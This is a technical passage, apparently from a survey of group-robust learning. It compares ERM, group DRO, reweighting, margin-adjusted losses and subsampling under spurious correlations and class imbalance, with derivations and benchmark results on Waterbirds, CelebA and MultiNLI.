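Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues simulated 3,000 training examples, 90% of them from the majority. Each example had 100 core features with variance 100 and 100 spurious features with variance 1. They trained logistic regression without regularisation on random features, weighting each group by the inverse of its frequency. Each random feature was a randomly weighted sum of the inputs, with negative values set to zero. With enough random features, the model fitted the training data perfectly.

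The lowest worst-group test error was 28.5%, from a model with too few features to fit all the training data. In models with many more features than examples, this error levelled off at around 55%. These larger models had lower average test error, so a designer who looked only at average error would choose one that misclassifies more than half of the worst group.

The large models performed very well on the majority groups, which differ from the minority groups only in how the attribute relates to the label. This suggests that the models relied on the spurious features. To test this, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues replaced those features with noise. A large model then had the lowest worst-group error, so size alone did not cause high worst-group error.

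Changing the majority share and the relative noise gave results in line with the memorisation argument. When the groups were equal in size, the large models had lower worst-group error than all the small ones. Small models did better only when the core features were at least as noisy as the spurious features (σ_core²/σ_spu² ≥ 1).

For Waterbirds, they passed each image through a fixed, pretrained neural network and again trained logistic regression on random features. The number of features ranged from 1 to 10,000, which is about twice the number of training images.

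| Model, trained with group weights | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|
| 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Models with zero training error | 0% | 42.4% at best |

ERM's worst-group test error was about 44%, so the group weights brought little benefit once the model could fit every image. The large models had their highest test error on waterbirds on land, a group with only 56 training images. The classifier labelled all 56 correctly, but what it learned from them did not carry over to new ones.

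The explanation assumes that the spurious feature is less noisy than the core feature. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues caution that this may not hold in real data, where the core features might be accurate but require a more complex classifier.

### When the core features are fully reliable

The failure can occur even when the core features are not noisy. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, study tasks in which the core features alone determine the label. They observed on image data that a classifier using only core features needs a longer w to reach m ≥ 1 on every example in a larger training set, possibly because larger sets contain more difficult examples. Since the minority is small, a short w can separate it using core features. A positive spurious weight then supplies part of the margin on the majority,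 and the combined w is shorter than one that separates both groups using only core features.

Let κ be the length needed to separate the minority alone divided by the length needed to separate all the data, in both cases with core features only. If the spurious feature is always +1 or −1, its weight in the shortest separator satisfies

1 − 2√κ ≤ w_s ≤ 1/κ − 1.

If κ = 0.04, the spurious weight is at least 0.6, so reversing the background of an example with m = 1 lowers m by at least 1.2 and makes the prediction wrong. If κ = 0.8, the spurious weight is at most 0.25.

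The max-margin classifier can also be good for the minority. Suppose the core feature always equals the label, the spurious feature is +1 or −1, and the training set contains all four combinations of the two features. The examples then lie at the corners of a square, and the max-margin boundary runs midway between the two classes. It does not depend on the spurious feature, even if only one example in a million is from the minority. ERM and group DRO again share a classifier, and this one makes no mistakes in any group. How well the classifier does on the minority therefore depends on where the examples lie, not on whether the two objectives coincide.

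### Real training stops before the limit

All the results for the logistic loss describe the limit of infinitely many steps, and training approaches that limit very slowly. Soudry and colleagues show that the training loss shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps, but the distance from the max-margin direction typically shrinks only as 1/log t. Halving that distance requires squaring the number of steps, for instance from a thousand to a million.

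The square example has an exact solution under the exponential loss e^(−m), which behaves like the logistic loss when m is large. If training starts from zero and takes very small steps, the values of m at time t are

majority: log(1 + 2pt)
minority: log(1 + 2(1 − p)t),

where p is the majority share and t is roughly the number of steps multiplied by the step size. They equal w_c + w_s and w_c − w_s, so they determine both weights.

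| Time t | w_s/w_c under ERM, p = 0.95 | w_s/w_c with equal group weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 10¹² | 0.05 | 0 |

Training accuracy is 100% at all four times and both methods have the same limit, but ERM still relies partly on the spurious feature after a million units of time. Early steps create this reliance because the spurious feature agrees with the label in most examples, and later gradients are too small to remove it quickly. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that in such tasks the ratio of the spurious contribution to the core contribution generally falls as 1/log t, with a factor that increases with p.

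They also isolated this effect in neural networks. They built a dataset with equal numbers of majority and minority examples, then copied the majority examples until they outnumbered the minority ten to one. Copying does not change the max-margin classifier, yet the networks trained on the enlarged set relied more on the spurious feature.

Early training also differs when the classes themselves are unequal in size. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small neural network on four MNIST digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10. Under ERM, the network distinguished the two common digits by step 40, but the two rare ones only at step 183. With inverse-frequency weights, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70.

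They explain the order with a simplified model that uses the squared loss. If the common classes are R times as large as the rare classes, the model learns to distinguish the common ones about √R times as fast as the rare ones. Weights proportional to one over the square root of class size remove the difference in speed, but the model ends at the same point with or without them. Reweighting and group DRO can therefore help if training stops early enough, so the next section includes early stopping with regularisation among the remedies.

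The weights fade to different degrees by the end of training. In *Contextures*, Zhai (2025) repeated the six-image experiment with the logistic loss and trained until the loss was so small that the computer rounded it to zero. When the classifiers were scaled to length 1, those from reweighting and group DRO were still about 0.06 away from ERM's.

### Losses with a heavier tail

The equivalence also depends on the exponential tail of the logistic loss. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues replace it with a polynomially tailed loss, which for large m shrinks like 1/m^α, with α positive. A weight q then has a lasting effect, because

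q/m^α = 1/(m/q^(1/α))^α.

With the logistic loss, a weight subtracts a constant from m, and this becomes negligible as m grows. Here it divides m by a constant, which matters equally at every scale. On separable data, gradient descent tends to the direction of length 1 that separates the data and minimises

Σ_i q_i / (y_i(w·x_i))^α.

This direction depends on all the examples and their weights, while the max-margin direction depends only on the support vectors.

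For two examples of length 1 at right angles, with weights 1 and q and α = 1, minimising the sum gives the second example a margin q^(1/3) times that of the first. The second example therefore needs a weight of 8 to have twice the margin of the first. Under the logistic loss, the two margins are equal in the limit for any q.

The same cube appears in a theorem by Wang, Chatterji and colleagues about classes of unequal size. Their model has one cluster of examples for each label, with the cluster centres at right angles and many more features than examples. The larger class has τ times as many training examples as the smaller, while the test set is balanced. They prove that with α = 1 and a weight between τ³/2 and 2τ³ on the smaller class (the usual inverse-frequency weight would be τ), the test error can go to zero as the dataset and the number of features grow. Under the same conditions,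 the max-margin classifier has a test error of at least 1/8 if τ is large enough.

Changing the loss does not help by itself. In their simulation with a million features and 100 examples, the classifier trained with the unweighted polynomially tailed loss had a large test error, as did the max-margin classifier. The heavier tail lets the weights affect the result, but the designer still has to choose them well. In the repeat of the MNIST experiment with this loss, Zhai found that the distance between ERM and the weighted methods exceeded 0.22 and was still growing.

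Wang, Chatterji and colleagues also trained neural networks on 2% of CelebA until the networks fitted every training image. Only 33 of these images showed blond men. The test set had 180 images from each group, so test accuracy was the mean of the group accuracies. Inverse-frequency weights had little effect on test accuracy with the usual cross-entropy loss, which is the logistic loss when there are two classes. With the polynomially tailed loss, the weights raised test accuracy significantly, and squaring them raised it further. Among the methods that did not use group DRO, the weighted polynomially tailed loss also had the highest worst-group accuracy.

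## What makes the objectives differ again: regularisation, unequal margins and discarded data

A heavier-tailed loss makes group weights matter on separable data, but practitioners more often keep the logistic loss. They instead stop the training loss from approaching zero, require larger margins in small groups, or discard examples from large groups.

### How a penalty limits memorisation

An ℓ2 penalty adds λ|w|² to the training objective, so making w longer to lower the loss now also increases the penalty. In the earlier model with many noise features, memorisation increases this penalty too. Let u_i be the memorised part of the fit, meaning the amount that the noise weights contribute to m_i. As before, memorising this much adds u_i²/σ_noise² to |w|², where σ_noise² is the squared length of an example's noise part.

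Suppose group g has total weight q_g in the objective, so that each of its n_g examples has weight q_g/n_g. Under ERM this is 1/n for every example. Under group DRO, q_g is the group's weight at the saddle point. At the optimum, a little more memorisation would raise the penalty by as much as it lowers the loss:

2λ u_i / σ_noise² = (q_g / n_g) |ℓ′(m_i)|,

where ℓ′ is the slope of the loss. The slope of the logistic loss never exceeds 1 in size, so

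u_i ≤ σ_noise² q_g / (2λ n_g).

For a group of 56 examples with a total weight of one half and σ_noise² = 1, the bound is 45 at λ = 0.0001, far more than any example needs. At λ = 0.1 it is 0.045, so nearly all of the fit has to come from the core and spurious features. A weight on the core feature raises m for every example at once, so a penalty can suppress memorisation and still leave that feature in use.

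Early stopping has a similar effect. After t gradient steps of size η from zero, u_i is at most ηtσ_noise² q_g/n_g, which is the same bound with λ = 1/(2ηt). Kini, Oymak and colleagues observed this correspondence in simulations of linear classifiers in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (2021). A classifier trained with a small penalty had nearly the same mean error over the two classes as an unpenalised one stopped when its w reached the same length. In one case, a million steps with the penalty matched about 300 without it.

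Once the classifier can no longer memorise the training examples, using the shared features to reduce the loss on one group can increase it on another. In the two-feature example with m_c = 1, m_s = 2 and a majority share of 95%, the symmetry argument for group DRO still holds because the penalty does not depend on the sign of w_s. With many examples per group, group DRO again has an error of 15.9% in every group.

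Strong regularisation makes ERM worse on the minority. A very strong penalty, or a single gradient step from zero, makes w proportional to the average of yx, which is (m_c, r m_s) = (1, 1.8). The minority error is then 89.7%, compared with 76.8% for unpenalised least squares on the population. Regularisation therefore helps the minority only when the objective gives the minority enough weight.

### Regularised group DRO in neural networks

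Sagawa and colleagues demonstrated this combination on neural networks in 2019. For the image datasets, they raised λ from its usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. In separate runs, they kept λ at 0.0001 and stopped after one pass through the data, instead of 300 on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Regularisation | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
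|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| | Strong penalty | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| | Early stopping | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Standard | 99.9% | 41.1% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| | Strong penalty | 40.4% | 37.8% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
| | Early stopping | 14.2% | 25.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% |

With standard regularisation, the CelebA results match the equivalence theory. The ERM and group DRO networks both fit the training images and reach 41.1% on the worst test group. The strong penalty raises group DRO to 86.7% and lowers ERM to 37.8%. On Waterbirds, ERM's worst-group accuracy falls from 60.0% to 21.3% under the strong penalty and to 6.7% with early stopping, in line with the two-feature calculation. Under the strong penalty, group DRO's average test accuracy is only 2.3 points below ERM's on CelebA and is 0.9 points above it on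 Waterbirds.

The first row of the table does not fit the limit theory. Both Waterbirds networks classify every training image correctly, yet group DRO is 17 points better on the worst test group. Each waterbird group has 642 test images, so sampling error could explain a few points of that difference but not all 17. Kini and colleagues repeated the comparison over ten runs, and group DRO was again better, though by less (75.2% against 68.1%). The theory describes linear classifiers trained without a penalty for infinitely many steps. These networks learn their own features, stop after 300 passes and have a weak penalty, and any of these could account for the difference.

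The right form of regularisation also depends on the model. On MultiNLI, stronger penalties did not help the language model BERT, but stopping after three passes through the training data instead of 20 did. Early stopping raised group DRO's worst-group test accuracy from 66.4% to 77.7%, but ERM's only from 65.7% to 66.0%. *STaR-DRO* (2026) reports that penalties did help a newer language model with three billion parameters, trained with a variant of group DRO. Stronger regularisation lowered every group's validation loss and narrowed the range of group losses from 0.22–0.34 to 0.21–0.29.

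### Correcting for group size

A penalty limits memorisation unequally across groups. The bound on u_i is inversely proportional to n_g, so at equal total weight the classifier can memorise each example in a group of 56 up to 62 times as much as each example in a group of 3,498. In the strongly penalised Waterbirds network, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. The group with the highest training loss may therefore not have the highest expected loss.

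Sagawa and colleagues correct for this by minimising

max over g of (R_g(w) + C/√n_g),

where R_g is the training loss. The added term is a rough estimate of the group's generalisation gap, and its rate comes from standard theoretical bounds. The designer chooses C on validation data. At C = 2, the value that worked best on Waterbirds, the term is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The two groups tie when the smaller one has a training loss 0.23 lower. In the notation of Słowik and Bottou, this is group DRO with an allowance of −C/√n_g. Adding the same terms to ERM would change nothing, because their weighted average is a constant.

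On Waterbirds, the correction raised worst-group test accuracy by 5.9 points but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the generalisation gaps differed less, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%. When C is too large, the correction overcompensates. At C = 4, performance improved on waterbirds on land but worsened on landbirds on land.

Choosing C requires validation data with enough examples of the rare groups. The Waterbirds validation set splits each kind of bird evenly between backgrounds, and Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning would be harder and noisier on a validation set as skewed as the training set.

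### Requiring larger margins in small groups

Kini and colleagues allow training to continue to zero loss but change the classifier it approaches. Their vector-scaling loss for an example in group g is

ω_g log(1 + e^(ι_g) e^(−Δ_g m)),

with a weight ω_g, an additive term ι_g and a multiplicative factor Δ_g. When m is large, this is close to

e^(−(Δ_g m − ι_g − log ω_g)).

The additive term and a weight both shift the exponent only by a constant, so neither has a lasting effect. The factor Δ_g has a lasting effect because it multiplies m.

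Kini and colleagues prove the consequence for any separable training set and any positive weights and factors. Among classifiers of length at most R, take the one with the lowest total loss. As R grows, its direction approaches that of the solution to

minimise |w| subject to y_i(w·x_i) ≥ 1/Δ_g for every example i in every group g.

With equal factors, this is the max-margin classifier. When the factors depend on the class, it is a cost-sensitive support vector machine, an older method that requires a larger margin for one class than for the other. When the factors depend on the group, Kini and colleagues call it a group-sensitive support vector machine. Halving a group's factor doubles the margin required for that group.

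The proof compares exponents as in the earlier argument for group DRO, with Δ_g m in place of m. Any clearly different direction has a larger loss than the solution above at the same length R, by a factor that grows exponentially with R. The weights and additive terms change this factor only by a constant multiple, so they do not affect the limit.

For example, let the nearest example of a small class be at x = 1 and the nearest of a large class at x = −1. With factors of 1/3 for the small class and 1 for the large one, the constraints are w + b ≥ 3 and w − b ≥ 1. The shortest solution is w = 2 and b = 1, which puts the boundary at x = −0.5, three times as far from the small class as from the large one. With equal factors, the boundary would be at x = 0.

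*Balancing the Scales* (2025) objects that multiplicative factors amount to rescaling the feature vectors, a standard step whether or not the data are imbalanced. The algebra is right, since Δ_g m = y(w·(Δ_g x)). But unlike ordinary rescaling, this factor varies by group and applies only during training. It shrinks the rare examples towards the origin, so a classifier needs a longer w to give them the same margin.

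Each example must also be scaled by its own factor. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (Mor and Carmon, 2025) analyses a common multi-class version that computes one score per class and multiplies each score by that class's factor, regardless of the example's label. With two classes, this version converges to the ordinary max-margin classifier for any choice of factors. With more classes, it can fail to fit separable data. Using the factor for the example's own class instead works.

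Mor and Carmon also find that subtracting a constant from each class's score after training can correct class imbalance, even though additive terms in the loss have no effect in the limit. In a binary classifier, however, this only shifts the boundary. In Waterbirds, where both labels have a rare subclass, the boundary is tilted towards the spurious feature, so shifting it lowers the error on one rare subclass and raises it on the other.

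### Which margins to require

In *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025) show why equal margins disadvantage a small class. They study the max-margin classifier when the numbers of features and examples are comparable. On new data from two Gaussian classes, each class's scores follow a normal distribution. On the training data, the scores follow the same distribution, except that every score short of the margin is raised to it. In a simulation with 10,000 examples and 4,000 features, more than half of the minority class's distribution lay short of the margin, so most of its training examples reached the margin only because of overfitting.

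Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022), in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*, derive suitable factors for groups. Their model extends the two-feature model to d features, each with noise of variance 1. The core and spurious features have mean vectors of length m_c and m_s. When d is very large, the examples are almost orthogonal and every one of them becomes a support vector, with m_i exactly 1/Δ_g. Since |x_i|² is about d, the classifier is approximately

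w ≈ (1/d) Σ_i y_i x_i / Δ_g(i),

where g(i) is the group of example i. The core parts of all the terms point the same way, but the spurious parts of the majority and the minority have opposite signs. The spurious weight is therefore proportional to

n_maj/Δ_maj − n_min/Δ_min.

With equal factors, the majority dominates. With factors proportional to group size, the two terms cancel.

The table shows this approximation for 950 majority and 50 minority examples, with d = 100 million and m_c² = m_s² = 1,000. It includes subsampling, which trains on 50 examples from each group.

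| Training method | Minority error | Majority error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal factors (ERM, fixed weights or group DRO) | 37.6% | practically 0% | 1.9% |
| Factors proportional to group size | 8.4% | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Subsampling | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

Unequal factors and subsampling both remove the spurious weight, but unequal factors give lower error because the noise in w is averaged over all 950 majority examples instead of 50.

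Behnia and colleagues prove matching bounds, for an exponential version of the loss. Write S = m_c² + m_s² for the total signal. If each Δ_g is within a factor of two of the group's share of the data, the worst-group error is with high probability at most

Φ(−c S/√d)

for some positive constant c, however unequal the groups are. The proof requires the core signal to be at least as strong as the spurious one, and d to be at least of order n² log n and of order nS. They suspect that the n² requirement is unnecessary.

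They also prove that without multiplicative factors, no choice of weights and additive terms can bring the error below

Φ(−c S √(n/d) (n_min/n_maj + (m_c² − m_s²)/S + c₁√(log(n/δ)/S))),

where c₁ is another constant and δ the probability that the bound fails. To see the difference, let m_c = m_s and let d grow, with n = d^(1/4), S = d^(9/16) and n_maj/n_min = d^(3/16). The error with tuned factors goes to zero, while the error without them stays above a positive constant. (The paper's own example combines exponents that imply less than one minority example.)

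### The cost of small factors early in training

A small factor has the opposite effect at the start of training. At w = 0 and with no additive term, an example's gradient is proportional to ω_gΔ_g, so a small Δ_g acts like a small weight. *Ultra-imbalanced classification guided by statistical information* (2024) raises a related concern about extreme imbalance, where many minority examples have a negative m. At m = −2, a factor of 0.29 cuts the logistic loss from 2.13 to 1.02, and training does less to correct the mistake.

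Larger weights or additive terms for the minority offset this effect, and the proof by Behnia and colleagues requires such an offset. In simulations by Kini and colleagues, a loss with only additive terms could outperform one with only multiplicative factors if training stopped early enough. Unequal margins therefore suit long training, whereas group DRO needs early stopping or a strong penalty.

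Kini and colleagues tested the parts of the loss on Waterbirds with a neural network trained for 300 passes. They divided each group's size by that of the largest group and raised the result to the power 0.3 to get Δ_g, so Δ_g is 0.29 for the smallest group. The table gives worst-group test accuracy averaged over ten runs, with standard deviations between 1.0 and 2.6 points.

| Loss | Average loss | Group DRO |
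|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 68.1% | 75.2% |
| With additive terms | 70.1% | 74.3% |
| With multiplicative factors | 75.4% | 79.9% |
| With both | 76.7% | 78.9% |

The multiplicative factors account for most of the improvement, as the theory predicts. For linear classifiers, the group DRO column should equal the other column in the limit, but it is again higher.

Their results for class imbalance are less favourable to multiplicative factors. They reduced five of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, to a hundredth of their size. Accuracy on balanced data was 62.7% with the ordinary loss, 78.2% with additive terms, 73.3% with multiplicative factors and 79.1% with both. Slow training is a likely reason, since in a related experiment a network with multiplicative factors had fitted only about 93% of the training images after 200 passes. They also chose the settings on the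 data they used to measure accuracy, which favours the loss with the most settings.

### Why discarding examples moves the boundary

Giving an example a smaller positive weight does not change the max-margin classifier, but removing it can, because it may be a support vector. Subsampling therefore works on separable data where reweighting fails. This is surprising under standard learning theory, because more classifiers fit a smaller training set perfectly, so a guarantee that covers all of them can only get weaker.

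In *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2023) explain the benefit of discarding data in terms of the most extreme examples in each group. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.51 on average, and the largest of 10,000 is 3.85. So a large group extends further from its centre than a small one with the same distribution.

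When the classes are of unequal size, this shifts the boundary. Suppose a majority class of 10,000 examples has mean −4 and a minority class of 100 has mean 4, both with standard deviation 1. The rightmost majority example is at about −4 + 3.85 = −0.15, and the leftmost minority example is at about 4 − 2.51 = 1.49. The max-margin boundary is midway between them, at 0.67, which is closer to the minority's mean than to the majority's and gives a minority error of 0.043%. Cutting the majority to 100 examples returns the boundary to about 0 and lowers the minority error to 0.003%.

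With unequal groups inside each class, the boundary tilts. Return to the two-feature model, let w have length 1, and let X(n) be the largest of n standard normal draws. The smallest values of m are about

majority: w_c m_c + w_s m_s − X(n_maj)
minority: w_c m_c − w_s m_s − X(n_min).

At w_s = 0, the majority has the smaller value because X(n_maj) is larger. The max-margin classifier raises the majority's value by increasing w_s until the two values are equal or w_s/w_c reaches m_s/m_c, the best ratio for the majority alone. Suppose that m_c = 4 and m_s = 2, and that each label has 10,000 majority and 100 minority examples. The two values are equal at w_s = (3.85 − 2.51)/4 = 0.34. The minority error is then 0.10%, compared with 0.003% after subsampling.

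Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that if X(n_maj) exceeds X(n_min) by at least 2m_s plus small terms, ERM converges to the ratio m_s/m_c, as if the minority were absent. With high probability, subsampling then has a lower worst-group error than ERM. If the ratio of group sizes is fixed, however, the difference between the two maxima shrinks slowly as both groups grow. Larger datasets therefore meet the condition only if the groups are more unequal or the spurious feature is weaker.

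The effect disappears when the data have no tails. For a uniform distribution on [−1/2, 1/2], the largest of 100 draws is 0.490 on average and the largest of 10,000 is 0.4999. When the groups have such distributions, ERM converges to w_s = 0 without subsampling. For classes, Chaudhuri and colleagues show that ERM does at least as well as subsampling with a probability that stays above a positive constant.

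The errors in the Gaussian examples are all far below 1%, because one or two features can separate thousands of examples only if the classes barely overlap. The tail argument explains the direction of the effect, but it does not by itself explain the large errors seen on images.

### A test with four features

Chaudhuri and colleagues tested subsampling on networks fine-tuned on Waterbirds and CelebA. They reduced each network's 2,048 final features to the first four principal components, the directions in which the features vary most, and trained linear classifiers on these. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

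| Dataset | Features | ERM | Subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4 components | 66% | 89% |
| | All 2,048 | 63% | 88% |
| CelebA | 4 components | 40% | 83% |
| | All 2,048 | 36% | 83% |

The two methods differ about as much with four features as with 2,048, so the linear classifier does not need thousands of noise features to fail on the worst group. The group distributions had visible tails, which is consistent with the theory, but the results do not establish that tails are the cause. If no linear classifier separates the training data using the four features, ERM would favour the majority simply because it minimises the average loss, and balancing the data would help for the same reason.

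The experiment compares ERM with subsampling, not with group DRO. On separable features, group DRO without regularisation would converge to the same classifier as ERM. On non-separable features, it might match or outperform subsampling.

### What subsampling wastes

Balancing Waterbirds by subsampling leaves 224 of 4,795 training images, and balancing CelebA the same way leaves 5,548 of 162,770. *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning* (2026) gives an error guarantee for subsampling whose main term depends on the number of examples kept. This term is larger than the corresponding term for oversampling, which adds minority examples and keeps the whole majority.

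Kini and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy on Waterbirds, using linear classifiers on random features computed from a fixed network. Subsampling had a lower worst-group error than both the ordinary and the group-sensitive support vector machine, but its overall error was more than three times that of either. They had not tuned the group-sensitive margins carefully. In their simulations of two Gaussian classes with a 5% minority, a cost-sensitive support vector machine with the best margin ratio beat subsampling on both mean class error and overall error.

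Averaging over many subsamples recovers some of the discarded information. *A replica analysis of under-bagging* (2024) finds that extra majority examples steadily improve the average of classifiers trained on many balanced subsamples, but do not change the performance of a classifier trained on just one. In the high-dimensional Gaussian model above, each subsample contains all 50 minority examples and a different 50 from the majority. Averaging the weight vectors spreads the majority's contribution over all 950 majority examples. The average has the same direction as the classifier with factors proportional to group size, so the minority error falls from 15.9% to 8.4%.

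## When minimising the worst-group loss disappoints

Averaging over many subsamples makes use of the majority examples that a single subsample discards, but every subsample contains the same few minority examples. Group DRO is also limited by how few there are, because it estimates a rare group's loss from them. It can also disappoint when a group's class labels are noisy, when the loss doesn't track the error rate well, or when group labels are missing or wrong.

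### Estimating a loss from few examples

A group's average training loss is an estimate with a standard error proportional to 1/√n_g, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group. If a classifier chosen in advance has a true error of 20% in every group, its measured error has a standard error of 5.3 percentage points on the 56 Waterbirds training images of waterbirds on land, and 0.7 points on the 3,498 images of landbirds on land.

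Training makes the problem worse because it searches many classifiers, and some fit the 56 images by chance. For linear classifiers with d features, the largest difference between training and population error is typically of order √(d/n_g). With ten features, this is 0.42 for the smaller group and 0.05 for the larger, ignoring constants. The C/√n_g adjustment described earlier accounts for this difference between the groups but does not reduce the uncertainty about the small group's loss.

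Giving a rare group more weight therefore reduces bias at the price of variance. Consider a linear regression with five independent standard normal features and noise of variance 1. Group A has 950 examples and group B has 50, and the groups' true coefficient vectors are a distance Δ apart. If B has weight q in the objective, its expected loss exceeds the noise by approximately

(1 − q)²Δ² + 5((1 − q)²/950 + q²/50).

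The first term is the bias from also fitting A, and the second is the variance. ERM has q = 0.05, which gives 0.90Δ² + 0.005. With plenty of data, group DRO would use q = 0.5, which equalises the two groups' losses. This weight gives 0.25Δ² + 0.026. If Δ² is below about 0.033, ERM has the lower expected loss on B, even though the extra weight was meant to protect B.

When a group has fewer examples than features, its training loss may be almost uninformative. Awasthi, Kale and Pensia (2024) illustrate this in *Semi-supervised Group DRO* with three groups and the squared loss. The outcome is u·x in the first group and −u·x in the second, where u is an unknown direction. The third group is rare, and its features are σ times as large. Its outcome is either u·x for every example or −u·x for every example, but the learner does not know which.

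For σ = 10, the lowest possible worst-group loss is 3.3. With fewer than d examples from the third group, some predictor fits all of them exactly but still has a loss of order σ² on new examples from that group. Leaving the third group out is no better, because the first two groups then cancel out and the learner predicts zero everywhere, which gives a loss of 100 on the third group.

Yet one labelled example from the third group is enough to determine the sign, since u can be learned from the first two groups. Awasthi and colleagues turn this into a general method. They fit a predictor to each well-sampled group, find the one that suits the rare group, and use it to label the rare group's unlabelled examples. In a simulation with 20 features, the method was close to optimal with a single labelled example. It relies on at least one large group's best predictor also working well on the rare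 group, and the error guarantee weakens as that predictor does worse there.

### How much the majority can help

Whether any method can avoid the shortage depends on what the majority reveals about the minority. Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, study the case where it reveals little. They assume one feature between 0 and 1, densities that vary smoothly, and test data drawn equally from both groups. When the groups are the two classes, every method has, for some pair of distributions, an expected error that exceeds the lowest possible error by at least

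1/(600 n_min^(1/3)).

The bound does not depend on the number of majority examples. The best prediction at each point depends on whether the majority or the minority has the higher density there, and even exact knowledge of the majority's distribution is not enough to determine this. The constant is small (the bound is under 0.05% for 50 minority examples), so the result is informative mainly about the rate. Halving the bound takes eight times as many minority examples. A simple method achieves the same rate by subsampling the majority, dividing the interval into bins and predicting the more common label in each bin.

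When the groups share a labelling rule and differ only in their inputs, majority examples help where the inputs overlap. Let τ be the overlap, which is 0 if the groups have no inputs in common and 1 if their distributions are identical. The bound becomes

1/(200 (n_min(2 − τ) + n_maj τ)^(1/3)).

With 50 minority and 5,000 majority examples, raising τ from 0 to 0.5 increases the sum inside the brackets from 100 to 2,575, so the bound falls by a factor of about three.

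Chatterji and colleagues also trained neural networks to distinguish cats from dogs, starting with 2,500 images of cats and 500 of dogs. Adding only dog images raised accuracy on balanced test data by about six percentage points, while adding only cat images raised it little or not at all. They reached similar conclusions for networks trained with group DRO.

The theorem does not rule out better results for linear classifiers, because it excludes additional structure such as a linear rule. In the earlier high-dimensional Gaussian example, where the groups shared their core feature and their noise, using all 950 majority examples reduced the minority error to 8.4%, from 15.9% with subsampling.

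### Collecting examples where they are needed

A designer who can still collect data has a better option than reweighting. Suppose there are m groups and the goal is a worst-group error within ε of the lowest possible. *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes* (2023) gives a lower bound of order dm/ε² examples when the dataset is fixed in advance, where d is the complexity of the model class (essentially the number of features for linear classifiers).

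Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2022), in *On-Demand Sampling*, showed that learning m groups need not take m times as many examples as learning one. Their algorithm requests examples from particular groups during training. It needs as many as learning a single group would, plus a term of order m log m/ε². It needs fewer examples because the two players in the group DRO game use them differently. The learner can improve the classifier with one example drawn from the current mixture of groups. The opponent needs an example from every group to compare their losses, but can reuse those examples to assess later classifiers.

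Later work extended the result to model classes of complexity d, which require on the order of (d + m)/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors. For d = 100 features, m = 20 groups and ε = 0.05, this is 48,000 examples instead of 800,000, ignoring constants.

Repeated requests take time, so Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025), in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, asked how many rounds of collection the saving requires. One of their constructions has groups of unequal difficulty. With 100 groups, suppose one group needs 1,000 examples, ten need 100 each and the other 89 need 10 each, but nobody knows which is which. Collecting everything at once means taking 1,000 from every group, or 100,000 in total. With three rounds, the designer can take

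1. 10 from each of the 100 groups, which settles 89 of them;
2. 100 from each of the remaining 11, which settles ten more;
3. 1,000 from the last group.

The total is 3,100. This example assumes that some classifier makes no errors in any group. Without that assumption, their algorithm obtains the full saving in about √m rounds.

### The best weight when features are numerous

If the dataset is fixed, the right weight for a small class depends on the number of features. *Thumb on the Scale* derives it for two Gaussian classes under the squared loss, with d and n both large and d below n. Let n₊ be the size of the smaller class and k the ratio of the larger class to the smaller. The weight that equalises the two classes' errors is

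k + (k − 1) d/(2n₊ − d).

With few features, the weight that equalises the errors is the usual inverse-frequency weight k. The required weight grows without limit as the number of features d approaches 2n₊, and beyond that point no weight equalises the errors.

The table shows solutions to the paper's equations for 1,000 examples, 100 of them in the smaller class. The noise has variance 1, and each class mean is 2 units from the midpoint.

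| Features | Training method | Minority error | Majority error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ERM | 20.7% | 0.2% |
| | Weight 9 (inverse frequency) | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| | Weight 17 (equal errors) | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| | Subsampling | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 180 | ERM | 22.4% | 0.4% |
| | Weight 9 (inverse frequency) | 7.5% | 3.9% |
| | Weight 81 (equal errors) | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| | Subsampling | 28.4% | 28.4% |

Weighting is much better than subsampling in both cases, but the exact weight matters less than the formula suggests. With 100 features, raising the weight from 9 to 17 barely lowers the minority's error and raises the majority's by 1.7 points. With 180 features, the weight that equalises the errors is worse for both classes. The paper's proof that this weight is optimal assumes that more weight always lowers the minority's error. That assumption fails here because a weight of 81 makes the classifier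 fit the noise in 100 examples.

Larger weights do better in the paper's image experiments, which replace d with the number of principal components that explain 99% of the variance, only 3 for CelebA. With 20 training examples, the larger weight gave a clearly lower worst-class error than inverse-frequency weighting.

When the data are separable, weights have no lasting effect and the margins matter instead. Lyu and colleagues identify three cases for a very rare class in high dimensions, based on how the number of features per minority example, d/n₊, compares with powers of |μ|, the distance from each class mean to the midpoint between the means.

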